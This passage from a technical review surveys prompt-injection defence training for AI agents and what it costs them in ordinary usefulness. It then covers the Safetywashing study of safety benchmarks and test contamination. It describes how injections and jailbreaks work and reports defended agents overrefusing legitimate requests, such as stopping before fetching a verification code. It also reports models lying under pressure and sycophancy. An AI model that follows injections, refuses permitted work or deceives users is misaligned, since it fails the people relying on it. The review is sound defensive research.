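Reinforcement learning preserved more of the clean score than fine-tuning in all six comparisons, probably because fine-tuning shows the agent only a recorded successful run and gives it no feedback on its own mistakes. He et al. suggest that the remaining losses occurred because a single score for a whole run is too crude. An agent that ignores the injection but stops too early gets the same 0 as one that obeys the attacker, though the two need different corrections. This explains why the agent might learn slowly, but not why it would get worse, since it gets no reward for stopping early.

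Collecting a larger number of successful attacks didn't reliably help either. PISmith's attacks succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the training cases, and RL-Hammer's on 33.39%. But the strongest of three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections, and 27.5% against the one trained the same way on RL-Hammer's. The test had only 40 cases, but the direction was the same in three of four such comparisons. The successful attacks were probably rewordings of a few tricks.

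### What PIPETTE changes

PIPETTE pays its attacker for new tricks. A language model describes how each successful injection works, for example by claiming that the user's task is already finished. The system condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of up to 32 strategies, and the attacker earns an extra reward:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack)

Success is 1 or 0, so the attacker gains nothing from an original attack that fails.

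The agent's training changes too. Before acting, the agent learns to check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gets a reward for each token y that it writes after an injection appears:

token reward = log [ P(y | told to ignore the injection) / P(y | told to obey it) ]

If the agent would write a word with probability 0.6 when told to ignore the injection and 0.2 when told to obey it, the reward for that word is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. The system centres and limits these rewards before adding them to the score for the whole run, so useful steps can be rewarded even in a run that fails.

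With all these changes, Qwen3-4B scored 64.95%, three tasks more than its undefended version, and Llama-8B scored 41.24%, one task more. Two larger models each completed one fewer task. PIPETTE therefore avoided the loss of usefulness, but its gains are too small to be evidence that robustness training improved ordinary work.

Testing the parts separately on Qwen3-4B is more informative. Adding the two checks raised the clean score by only one task, but the attacked score rose from 45.48% to 56.90% over 420 cases, and retention rose from roughly 76% to 94%. Checking each action against the user's request is close to instruction tracking, but here it helped mainly under attack.

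### Ignoring whatever comes last

An agent may stop working on a task because its training examples taught it a simpler rule than "follow the user". For example, if every injection in the training data comes at the end of the text, a model can fit the data by ignoring whatever comes last.

Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026) by putting two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt. They used versions of Llama-3 and Mistral trained with StruQ, which applies supervised fine-tuning, or SecAlign, which teaches the model to prefer an answer to the user over an answer to the injection. They counted a response as a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer from it. The table shows the results on MMLU questions.

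| Model and defence | Refused first question | Refused second question | Accuracy on second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The Llama-3 results exaggerate the problem because the prompt put the second question in the message type reserved for untrusted data, where a defended model is supposed to ignore instructions. Mistral's prompt put both questions in the user's message, so its results are better evidence of a positional shortcut. In another test with five questions per prompt, the undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version answered far less often from the second question onwards.

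The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues took 113 harmless prompts containing three words common in attacks and asked each model whether the prompt was an injection. The undefended Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the counts were 3, 17 and 0. These errors also aren't quite refusals, because a model that wrongly flagged a prompt might still have carried out the request.

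LakeraGuard, a separate filter, had the largest jump in false alarms, about 50 points. It flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with trigger words. It still flagged 47.7% after the trigger words were removed, so something else about those prompts caused most of the false alarms. The trigger-word explanation fits ProtectAI's filter better, since removing the words lowered its rate from 53.9% to 23.8%.

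### How Meta-SecAlign repaired the shortcut

An agent that ignores the last instruction can end up ignoring the user. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. A defended version of Llama-3.3-70B returned an empty reply.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) found that SecAlign reduced a model's attack-free score on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 6.2%. The researchers changed SecAlign's training data by putting about half the injections at the beginning of the untrusted text and by using the model's own answers as training targets instead of answers from an older OpenAI model.

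| Position of injections | Source of target answers | AgentDojo clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | None | 59.8% |
| End | The model itself | 15.5% |
| Beginning or end | Older OpenAI model | 15.5% |
| Beginning or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% |
| Beginning or end | The model itself | 84.5% |

Neither change was enough alone. Although GPT-5 was the stronger writer, training on its answers gave worse results than training on the model's own, probably because learning another model's style changes behaviour unrelated to security.

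The final score is also 24.7 points above the undefended model's, one of the largest clean gains from any defence. Practice can't explain the gain, because the training examples were short general requests with no tools. In the logs, the defended model no longer fails to produce a usable tool call or restarts the same calls over and over, but Chen and colleagues don't know why. The training probably repaired a fault specific to Llama-3.3-70B rather than providing a general benefit, since three other models in the paper each completed one or two fewer AgentDojo tasks after it.

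### The cost depends on the test

Llama-3.3-70B lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight ordinary benchmarks after Meta-SecAlign training. The largest loss was on WASP, a web-navigation test, where the percentages are consistent with a difference of one task in 37. Other models lost up to about three points. But when He et al. tested the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model on AgentDojo without attacks, it scored 29.90%, completing ten fewer tasks than the undefended model.

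In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses when they changed the form of the prompt by putting worked examples before the question, a common arrangement known as few-shot prompting. The prompts contained no attack or untrusted text.

| Test | Worked examples | Undefended Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 93.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
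| GSM8K | 1 | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 95.7% | 68.0% | 95.7% |
| MMLU | 0 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 5 | 82.8% | 28.4% | 82.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The Meta-SecAlign model retained its knowledge, but it often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. This is another failure to keep track of the instruction, and it was caused by training meant to improve that ability.

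The two papers conflict. Chen and colleagues also tested on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples, and they report 67.7% before training and 67.6% after. The other paper reports 56.3% for the undefended model, so the teams must have run the test differently. Differences in how they laid out the examples could explain much of the disagreement.

Similar failures occurred in longer conversations. Shilov and colleagues built 100 conversations with three independent requests each, one of which came with untrusted data. The undefended model completed 97% to 100% of the requests at every turn. When the untrusted data came with the second request, the Meta-SecAlign model completed that request only 43% of the time. When the data came with the first request, the model completed 71% of the second requests and 82% of the third, although those turns contained no untrusted data. In one conversation, it ignored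 a note asking for chocolate chip cookies and wrote a recipe for Pad Thai, then returned to the recipe when asked an unrelated question in the next turn.

Their own defence, Heads of Security, was trained on the same kind of examples but did not produce these habits. A language model's attention heads control how much it draws on each piece of earlier text, and the method changes only how strongly each head weights trusted and untrusted text. It trains 46,080 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million for Meta-SecAlign, so there is less room to learn an accidental rule.

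But Heads of Security, the smaller change, reduced the clean score on AgentDyn from 33.7% to 18.3%, while Meta-SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. AgentDyn's tool results often contain legitimate instructions that the agent needs, which it may have trouble using if it strongly discounts untrusted text. Meta-SecAlign looks worse on few-shot mathematics but better on AgentDyn.

### Agents that stop at a legitimate instruction

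The same difficulty appears in individual tasks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. A tool emails a verification code to an inbox the agent can read. The undefended model, Gemma-4-12B, fetches the code and changes the password, but a defended version stops and asks the user for the code.

This is overrefusal, though the agent never explicitly refuses. Its training penalized it for following injected instructions in tool results and gave it little practice at following useful ones. Gemma trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe left four of seven such tasks unfinished, and a version trained with supervised fine-tuning finished none. Dhouib and colleagues chose or designed these cases to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how common it is.

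Averages from three training runs give a better estimate of the effect on usefulness. The Meta-SecAlign recipe reduced Gemma's clean score from 84.5% to 77.3% on AgentDojo and from 61.7% to 45.6% on AgentDyn. On WorkBench, a set of simulated workplace tasks, it increased the score from 55.9% to 66.0%. The team's own method, RAISED, increased the WorkBench score from the same 55.9% to 61.5%, and the team suggests that this gain came from practice on similar multi-step tasks. But the Meta-SecAlign recipe gained more without such practice, so that explanation is doubtful. A second model, Nemotron, gained nothing on WorkBench from either method.

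### Measuring and limiting drift

To see how far training changes a model outside its intended purpose, Dhouib and colleagues measured output drift. They chose 500 ordinary questions that Gemma already answered correctly and recorded its answers. They then fed each answer, token by token, to the trained versions and compared the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to every possible next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

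D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log[ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, and q(v) is the trained model's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree exactly. If there are only two possible tokens and training lowers the probability of the more likely one from 90% to 80%, the divergence is about 0.037.

The team trained three versions on the same 5,000 attacked task records for the same 313 steps, changing only the training objective and its targets. Average drift was 0.044 with supervised fine-tuning, 0.029 with preference training and 0.001 with self-distillation.

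In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher for the copy under training. The teacher works through a task with no injection, and the system records its probabilities for each next token. The student then sees the same task, sometimes clean and sometimes with an injection, and training minimises

Σ D( teacher on clean text ‖ student on clean or attacked text )

This keeps the student close to its old behaviour on clean text and teaches it to respond to attacked text as though the injection were absent. The other two objectives don't match the original probabilities in this way, and preference training can even lower the probability of the good answer, as long as it lowers that of the bad answer more.

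Low drift on ordinary questions is partly to be expected from self-distillation, since its loss penalises drift directly. A model can also change its wording without getting worse, and Dhouib and colleagues don't claim to have shown that drift caused the lost scores. Still, RAISED kept clean scores of 83.5% on AgentDojo and 60.0% on AgentDyn, one task below the undefended Gemma on each. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, about the same as with the Meta-SecAlign recipe.

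SecPO has the same target in a different form:

defended model on attacked text = original model on clean text

Meta-SecAlign's loss compares the model being trained with the undefended model's behaviour on attacked text, which is the behaviour that needs to change. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on clean text as the reference. In the SecPO paper, Chen and colleagues report no noticeable drop in performance on nine ordinary benchmarks covering tool use, instruction-following, science and mathematics. On AgentDojo, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. But SecPO trains on the same sort of short requests as Meta-SecAlign, so it would be useful to test it on few-shot prompts and long conversations too.

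### What separates the losses from the gains

Of the possible causes, the source of the target answers has the strongest evidence. Changing only that source raised Llama-3.3-70B's AgentDojo score from 15.5% to 84.5%. Reasoning models similarly kept more of their accuracy when trained on refusals in their own words. But training a model to copy its own clean behaviour shouldn't improve that behaviour much, so a large gain like Llama-3.3-70B's needs another explanation.

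Variety in the training data also matters. Moving some injections to the beginning of the text removed a shortcut that had made the agent nearly useless. Agents trained on PIPETTE's more varied attacks had higher clean scores than agents trained on the other attackers' attacks in seven of eight comparisons, though PIPETTE's collections were also larger. Including tool results with legitimate instructions probably helps. Dhouib and colleagues found that, with the same objective, training on their own task records preserved more ordinary skill than training on other data.

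Rewarding task completion seems to help but is clearly not enough. AdvSim2Real and AgentSafeEvo rewarded completion, and their agents got better at clean tasks, but agents trained with plain reinforcement learning in PIPETTE got worse at them despite the same kind of reward. The agents that improved met new attacks or new tasks as they got better, and their rewards distinguished between kinds of failure. PIPETTE's agents trained on a fixed collection of injections with a reward of 1 or 0. Either difference could matter, as could the choice of model, but none of these papers varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

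## The safetywashing study of safety benchmarks

Developers use safety benchmarks to judge whether training made a model safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that about half of the safety benchmarks ranked them in much the same order as tests of general ability. A higher score on such a benchmark may only mean that a model is more capable. But because the study compares different models, it can't show how a particular kind of training changed a particular model.

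### The word and the idea behind it

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a July 2022 forum post, by analogy with greenwashing. His example of greenwashing was a small butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron spends more to advertise than to maintain. His AI example was a company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl may not have been the first to use the word, since a commenter remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018.

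A commenter on *beware safety washing*, a later forum post, pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows what the correct approach to AI safety is. Ren and colleagues tried to provide something that people could check. They thought safetywashing happened because work gets called safety research when a safety team produces it, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants.

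The safetywashing researchers wanted differential safety progress instead, which means improving a model's safety more than its other abilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had explained the idea by comparing two new models that improve on an existing one. The first scores higher on a safety metric and the same on general ability, while the second scores higher on both. The first is a clearer gain, because a more capable model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They called the unintended rise in general ability a "capabilities externality".

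### How the capabilities correlation works

Ren and colleagues started with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and tests of common sense and medical knowledge. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 benchmarks that varies most between models. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight (the squares of the weights add up to 1), then

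capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores. For 27 base models, which have had no post-training, it accounted for 78.3%.

The last step compares the capabilities score with a safety benchmark, with safety scores turned round where necessary so that higher always means safer. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models:

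ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100% if the two orders are the same, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

Five invented models show the whole procedure. The last column is the share of jailbreaks that each model resists. (A jailbreak is a message written to get a model to ignore its safety training.)

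| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | −2.0 | 30% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 0.0 | 55% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 20% | −0.5 | 45% | 70% |
| D | 70% | 30% | 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| E | 80% | 50% | 2.0 | 70% | 65% |

With only two capability benchmarks that rise together, each has a weight of about 0.71. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on both, so its capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.41) + 0.71 × (−1.41), or −2. The capabilities score accounts for 85% of the variance in this example.

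From lowest to highest, the models' order is A, C, B, D, E on capability and A, C, D, B, E on truthfulness. Only B and D differ, by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The order on jailbreaks is D, A, E, C, B, so Σd² is 22 and ρ is 1 − 132/120, or −10%. By this method, the truthfulness test looks like another capability test, but the jailbreak test doesn't.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams. The average correlation between pairs of their own capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The 40% threshold is a convention, and 26 models are too few to justify a much more precise one. A measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%. Even that range is too narrow, because eight of the 26 models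 are different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5, and so aren't independent.

As a second check, the study replaced the capabilities score with training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Most results were similar.

### Results by area

The table shows correlations for chat models and for image classifiers. The calibration results use MMLU accuracy in place of the capabilities score, and the vision results use ImageNet accuracy.

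| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in games) | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
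| | BBQ, unambiguous questions | 76.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Misuse | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |
| | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% |
| Robustness, text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| | GCG (automated jailbreaks) | −28.4% |
| Robustness, vision | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
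| | Projected gradient descent | −41.8% |

MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations, while in Chatbot Arena people vote between two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena's correlation is almost the same as the 61.5% for MATH, one of the 12 capability benchmarks. This partly supports the critics of preference training, in that a higher preference score is weak evidence of safety.

GPQA is less straightforward. Its creators hoped its difficult science questions would help researchers study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A test can be useful for that purpose even if a model's score on it measures only scientific knowledge. Ren and colleagues reply that many methods developed on such datasets are just ways of answering more questions correctly.

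More capable models were better at recognising what people consider wrong, but they were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of behaviour may generally be less correlated with capability than tests of knowledge, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

A benchmark's scoring rule can affect its correlation with general capabilities as much as its subject does. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the correlation was 81.2% with multiple-choice answers. It was 32.8% when models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether they were true, and 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative. Scoring only for truth rewards overrefusal, because a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to comment.

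Calibration provides the clearest example, because the mathematics explains the difference. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score can be divided into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Here accuracy means how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and lower Brier scores are better. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part of the score is zero for each. The second part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger one. If Brier score is used to measure calibration, the stronger model wrongly appears better calibrated. RMS calibration error, the square root of the first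 part, is zero for both.

WMDP scores have strong negative correlations with capability almost by definition. The benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and its score is reversed so that knowing less counts as safer. More capable models know more about most subjects, including these, so they score lower.

#### Robustness and instruction-following

Older text benchmarks such as AdvGLUE contain fixed examples with typos, paraphrases and misleading additions. AdvGLUE's 65.5% correlation with general capability is close to the 61.7% for the unaltered tasks it came from, so the alterations did not separate robustness from general skill. More capable models, however, resisted jailbreaks slightly less often. On a prompt injection test from the cybersecurity benchmark CybersecEval 2, the correlation was −18.6%, too small to distinguish from zero.

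Instruction-following was less correlated with capability in more hostile situations. The correlation was 57.8% on IFEval, whose requirements are simple and checkable. On RuLES, which gives a model rules to follow in 14 scenarios, it was 41.6% on the basic tests, 23.5% when users sent unrelated messages and 16.1% when they tried to trick the model. This fits the results of instruction hierarchy training, which improved resistance to conflicting instructions far more than ordinary scores. A model's capability and its ability to follow instructions under attack seem to be largely separate.

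The two vision results come from different sets of networks, so they aren't directly comparable. For ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs, Ren and colleagues used ordinary classifiers. For projected gradient descent, they used about 60 classifiers, nearly all of them adversarially trained. More than 50 of these are versions of four ResNet designs trained at many attack strengths, mostly taken from the transfer study by Salman and colleagues. The −41.8% therefore largely reflects the capability that networks lose through robustness training, and it is weak evidence about what happens when developers make ordinary networks larger.

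### Working on what scale leaves unsolved

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should usually leave aside whatever will improve anyway as models get larger, and work on flaws that will remain or get worse. In their results, those flaws include sycophancy, vulnerability to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge. They compare their argument to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount of it.

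A training method can also succeed by making a safety property improve with scale. If a widely used method made larger models reliably harder to attack, the correlation would go up, but the increase would be a sign of progress, and researchers could move on to other problems.

The safetywashing study recommends that the creators of a new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation and try to keep it low. It also considers a simpler safeguard, comparing safety methods only on the same model, but argues that this rule is too easy to abandon once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on damaged images, for example, used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later research moved away from them. Google DeepMind reported results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety metric, although the benchmark's creators had included them only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones.

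### Objections and replies

Newer models are usually more capable, and they have usually had more safety training too, because safety research has also advanced. A correlation between capability and a safety benchmark could therefore reflect how developers built their models rather than what the benchmark measures. The correlation could also change even if the benchmark's questions stayed the same. For example, if developers started removing weapons knowledge from their most capable models, WMDP's correlation could become positive.

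Results from base models, which have had no preference or refusal training, partly answer the objection. Their correlations were 69.7% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, 80.4% on GPQA and 90.5% on QuALITY, so safety training isn't needed to explain those results. The objection is correct for some other benchmarks. The correlation for jailbreaks written by people was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, it was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. Ren and colleagues accept that the correlations depend on training and recommend measuring them again as methods change.

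A property can also rise with capability and still matter. Suppose five increasingly capable models invent facts in 20%, 19%, 18%, 17% and 16% of their answers. The rank correlation between capability and reliability is 100%, but the next model will probably still invent facts in about 15% of its answers. Rank correlation measures how consistently reliability improves with capability, but not by how much. Ren and colleagues partly address this by also considering the slope, which is how much a score rises with capability, but their 40% threshold doesn't include it. Their stronger reply is that a safety researcher who works on general capability adds little, because it is, as Hendrycks and Mazeika put it, "obviously not neglected". That is persuasive for problems that scale will solve soon, but less so if people will rely on the models before then.

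Treating capability as neutral creates a related problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design weapons. A model could improve on every truthfulness and ethics test and still be more dangerous overall.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues make this point themselves, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example. In R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent runs were unsafe. One way to score it is specificity, the share of safe runs that the model correctly labels safe. Specificity had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, but a model that labeled every run safe would get a perfect score.

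R-Judge's official metric, F1, has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, and it has the opposite flaw. F1 combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe runs that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unsafe runs make up 52.7% of those recorded. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 1.054/1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested. A benchmark's capabilities correlation can be high or low depending on the metric, and in this case neither metric is adequate on its own.

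### Newer models and larger comparisons

The strongest models in Ren and colleagues' main analysis, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are long out of date. The largest newer comparison is by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 after checking for problems. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was strongly negative. The findings held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

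The safetywashing study's analysis of BBQ shows how a bias test can end up measuring reasoning. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their scores on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks.

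Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks graded in the same way tended to rank models similarly, a possible cause of correlation that Ren and colleagues didn't separate out. For a pair of benchmarks, both using a language model as judge was a better predictor of similar rankings than both covering the same subject. Most of the 12 benchmarks in the capabilities score are multiple-choice tests, so part of TruthfulQA's high correlation could come from its multiple-choice format. That would also help explain why the correlation dropped when models wrote their own answers.

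One number also summarises safety less well than it summarises capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. A single factor explained 47% of the variation across 134 models, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so there is no single correlation between "safety" and capability.

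Some newer benchmarks follow Ren and colleagues' advice to separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It gave each model a task that pressured it to say something false, such as writing a misleading press statement, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms to find out what the model believed. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's own belief, even if that belief was false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest under pressure (−59.9%). The scoring could explain some of the negative correlation with honesty, because a model with no consistent belief about a question can't be counted as lying about it, and small models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

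*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their tendency to avoid dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet did much better on safety than most models with higher ratings.

These figures depend heavily on which models a study includes. In Wang and colleagues' first nine models, R-Judge's specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16. R-Judge and AgentHarm also appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off vanished with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

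They then compared models from the same developer, which helps answer the objection about safety training because those models probably had more similar training. Within developers, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. The correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, and each developer had only a few models. Among models of similar capability, though, safety differed greatly between developers. Training choices evidently matter a great deal, and a correlation across all developers hides their effect.

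### What the correlation can't show about a training method

A correlation across models reflects all the ways released models differ, including size, data and safety training, whereas robustness training changes one model in one particular way. The correlation and the effect of the training can differ in either direction, as another five invented models show.

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted | Part due to capability | Part due to safety training |
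|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 45 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Q | 50 | 50 | 70 | 25 | 45 |
| R | 60 | 55 | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| S | 70 | 60 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| T | 80 | 65 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Truthfulness scores rise steadily with capability, so the benchmark's capabilities correlation is 100%. Suppose a developer trains model R to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Its truthfulness score rises from 55 to 65 while its capability score stays at 60. The whole gain is in safety, although the benchmark looks like a pure capability test. It would be wrong to dismiss the result because of the correlation.

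In this example, resistance to attacks has a capabilities correlation of exactly zero, even though every ten points of capability add five points of resistance. The correlation is zero only because the developers of the more capable models happened to do less safety training. Suppose someone trains model R on more ordinary tasks and on some attacks that teach it nothing. Its capability rises from 60 to 70, which raises its resistance from 55 to 60. The benchmark looks like a pure safety test because of the zero correlation, but this whole gain comes from capability.

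Image classifiers provide examples of both. ImageNet-A scores have a 97.9% correlation with ImageNet accuracy, but AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's ImageNet-A score by seven points and its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7, which seems too little to explain the whole gain. In the other direction, accuracy under projected gradient descent was negatively correlated with ordinary accuracy across the robust ImageNet networks. But when Yang and colleagues added dropout to a robust network for house numbers, its accuracy rose both with and without an attack.

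The correlation is most useful for comparing two finished models without knowing everything that differs between them. If a company says its new, larger model is safer because it scores higher on TruthfulQA, the 81.2% correlation is a good reason for doubt. Researchers can measure a training method's effect directly, and Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended reporting its effect on both a safety metric and general capability. By that standard, the refusals in SCOPE were a fairly clear case of differential progress on its safety metric, since they raised attack avoidance sharply and barely changed ordinary success. AdvSim2Real raised both its clean and its attacked scores, so a matched control would be needed to tell how much of the gain was safety.

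## How overlapping tasks and combined scores can mislead

Reporting a safety metric next to a capability score, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, only helps if each measures what it is meant to measure. In agent research, training tasks often resemble the benchmark, which inflates the capability score. Many security scores also mix an agent's skill with its resistance to attack.

### From leaked answers to familiar tools

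The worst kind of overlap is leakage, in which test items or their answers get into the training data. Developers usually check for it by searching both sets for shared runs of 13 words or word pieces. *Tmax* (2026), which presents a recipe for training agents to work at a computer's command line, reports no matches between its training tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of such work.

A search like this finds only copied text, so it misses paraphrased test items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader check that compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items and also looks for near-duplicates and similar meanings. Agents with web access can also find the answers during the test, which *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls search-time contamination. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026)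 offers a way to measure reliance on supplied answers by giving the agent a correct value in one run and a matched wrong value in another, then checking whether the score follows the correct one.

Training tasks can belong to the same family as the test tasks without sharing any items, and word searches are poor at detecting this. *Tev* (2026) compared Terminal-Bench tasks with one another on a scale where 1 means two tasks contain exactly the same words, and the similarity between nearest neighbours reached only 0.37. Since tasks from the same benchmark can score this low, a low similarity between training and test tasks doesn't show that they need different skills. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) discloses that its 1,063 training prompts come from the same task families as its evaluation.

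The loosest kind of overlap is a shared format or environment. In the *Tmax* tests, agents did worse with a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) that required more complex commands, which are especially hard for small models to write. So a small model could raise its score by learning the format without getting better at the tasks themselves.

*WorkWorlds* (2026) measured how much the environment matters by giving agents the same eight tasks in two settings. One was a simulated company built before anyone wrote the tasks, and the other contained materials that experts had selected for each task. The pass rate was 68.0% in the simulated company and 76.7% with the selected materials, because agents found the evidence they needed more often with those materials. The three agents gained by different amounts, so the gaps between them changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic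 AI* (2026) recommends separating training and test data by environment as well as by task, which SCOPE did not do.

### Giving every model the same practice

Removing every kind of overlap is hard, so Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed and tried giving every model the same practice at the test task before comparing scores. They don't regard such practice as cheating, and they compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, which the organisers allowed instead of trying to ban.

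They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

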